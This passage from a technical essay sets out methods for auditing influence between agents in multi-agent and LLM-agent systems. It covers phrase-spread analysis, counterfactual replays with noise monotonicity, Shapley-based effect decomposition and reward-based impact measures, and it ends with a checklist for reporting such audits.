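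Riedl and Rosas use this experiment as one of three examples, so their paper doesn't confirm it independently. They rank claims about synergy from weakest to strongest: detecting it, locating it, identifying its cause, controlling it and predicting it. Because Riedl assigned the prompts at random, differences between conditions are evidence that the prompts changed how the groups coordinated. These differences don't show which agents influenced which.

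Open networks have an enormous number of possible links. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, analysed three weeks of posts by 90,704 agents on MoltBook, a discussion site for AI agents. Testing every directed pair at the 5 per cent level would flag about 411 million pairs by chance. Yee and Koh instead looked for phrases of two to five words that appeared in posts by at least two agents, and treated the earliest post as the origin. A shared phrase is weak evidence of influence, because agents built on the same language model may produce it independently, and the dataset doesn't record which model each agent used.

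Yee and Koh's two statistical models of how phrases spread are also hard to reconcile. In one, the probability that an agent adopts a phrase initially rises with each exposure. In the other, each additional exposure is associated with a 47 per cent lower rate of adoption. They interpret both results as diminishing returns, but diminishing returns alone would make the rate rise more slowly, not fall.

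### Replaying a run with a different action

An auditor who can rerun the system can ask what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, measure how much of an action's effect on the final outcome passes through other agents. In their main example, an AI recommends treatments for a simulated patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override it. A different recommendation might have saved the patient because it was a better treatment, or because it would have changed what the clinician did. To find the part that passes through the clinician, the auditor would:

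1. Draw a set of random events that is consistent with the recorded run.
2. Replay the run with the same random events but a different recommendation, and note what the clinician does.
3. Replay it again with all of the AI's original recommendations, but make the clinician act as in step 2.
4. Repeat this for many draws, and compare the survival rate in the step 3 replays with the recorded outcome.

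Even complete knowledge of the policies isn't enough for step 1. Suppose that in the discrete example the source and the target both played 1. What the target would have done after a 0 depends on how it chooses. If it had already decided to copy the source, whatever the source played, it would certainly have played 0. If it chooses by comparing a random number with its probability of playing 1, and the number stays the same, it would have played 0 with probability 2/3. If it draws a new number, the probability is 3/4. All three mechanisms give the same policy, so no amount of querying can distinguish them.

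Triantafyllou and colleagues resolve this by assuming *noise monotonicity*, which means that each variable's possible values have an order and a higher random number never leads to a lower value. They tested the assumption in a game where six agents move through a graph and the true mechanism was known. Small errors in the estimated policies had little effect on the influence estimates, but assuming the wrong order of actions could cause large errors.

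The actions selected in the sepsis simulation were those whose replacement would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. When the clinician's trust in the AI was set at 0.6, nearly 40 per cent of the selected AI actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. Each estimate used 100 replays, so some actions with true effects slightly below 0.8 were probably selected by chance.

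Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, then divided an action's total effect between the agents and the environment. In one simulated case, a different treatment by the clinician would have raised the chance of success from 0 to 0.82. Of this increase, 0.374 came from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 from the direct change in the patient's condition. The effects through individual agents do not generally add up to the effect through all of them, and in the sepsis tests the discrepancy reached 95 per cent. The paper uses the *Shapley value* to get shares that do add up, averaging each agent's added effect over every order in which the agents could be included.

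A share of zero doesn't mean that an agent wasn't influenced. In another test, a language model gave instructions to two robots in a grid world. When the researchers made one robot pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions, but its share of the effect was zero because it could not act on the environment directly. An audit of influence over behaviour would have counted that change in instructions.

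The second paper acknowledges that assumptions like noise monotonicity often fail in practice, and suggests reporting a range of possible effects instead of a single number. With hosted language models, an auditor often can't hold the randomness fixed. They can instead rerun the system many times with each action and compare average outcomes, with the same sampling error as repeated queries to a model that returns only text. This estimates the average effect of an action without assuming noise monotonicity, but it doesn't show what would have happened in one particular run.

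### Measuring effects on returns

Another kind of audit measures what the source can do to the target's future reward. Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the impact of agent i on agent j in situation s as

U = max Qⱼ(s, a) − min Qⱼ(s, a)

where Qⱼ is agent j's expected long-term reward, and the maximum and minimum run over agent i's possible actions while the other agents' actions stay fixed. Averaging U over situations gives the *total impact measurement*.

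Impact can be zero when transfer entropy is positive, and the reverse. If the target copies the source but earns the same reward whatever either of them does, the impact is zero, though the transfer entropy can be positive. If the source takes the target's food without changing how the target acts, the impact is positive and the transfer entropy may be zero. Impact also covers harmful actions that the source rarely takes, and it is measured in units of reward, so a limit on it is easier to interpret than a limit in bits.

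The expected rewards usually come from a learned model. Pieroth and colleagues proved that the error in the impact is at most twice the model's largest error. But the impact is the highest expected reward minus the lowest across the source's actions, so it can't be negative, and random errors make independent agents look influential. Suppose a source has no impact and the estimate for each of its two actions has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The estimated impact then averages 0.11. With five actions, it averages 0.23.

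This bias appeared in randomly generated environments with five agents, where the exact influence could be calculated. The estimates improved with training, but the final errors were larger when more of the agents were independent. In a coin-collecting game with three agents, the estimates matched the rules about which agents could impose penalties on others. The game offers no case of zero influence to compare against, though, because agents that can't impose penalties can still block others or take their coins.

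### What the audit should report

Riedl and Rosas propose 14 items for reporting claims about synergy, and most of them carry over to influence. They accept that there can be good reasons to depart from the list, but want auditors to state those reasons and to mark any item they can't answer as unanswered. With the problems described above added, a checkable influence audit should report:

- **The claim:** the exact quantity and its units, the direction and time lag, and whether the evidence comes from observation or intervention.
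- **The data:** the number of runs, steps and triples, the entropy of each agent's actions, and whether the agents were still learning.
- **The estimator:** the history lengths, any bins or network settings, the bias correction, and how the result changes under at least one reasonable alternative.
- **The baseline:** how the auditor made the surrogates, what they preserve, how many there were, and their average estimate.
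- **All the tests:** the number of pairs, delays and settings tried, the correction used, and the p-values of the pairs that failed as well as those that passed.
- **Assumptions:** for continuous data, what justifies the stated error rate, and for replays, what the auditor assumed about randomness.
- **Checks with known answers:** the false-positive rate for agents that never met, the detection limit for planted links, and the results on simple cases such as copying and exclusive-or.
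- **Materials:** the code, random seeds and software versions, and the log itself if the auditor can release it.

A negative finding for ten agents might then read: "We found no links among 90 pairs. With 1,000 triples per pair, our procedure detects immediate copying of 0.015 bits or more at least 80% of the time."
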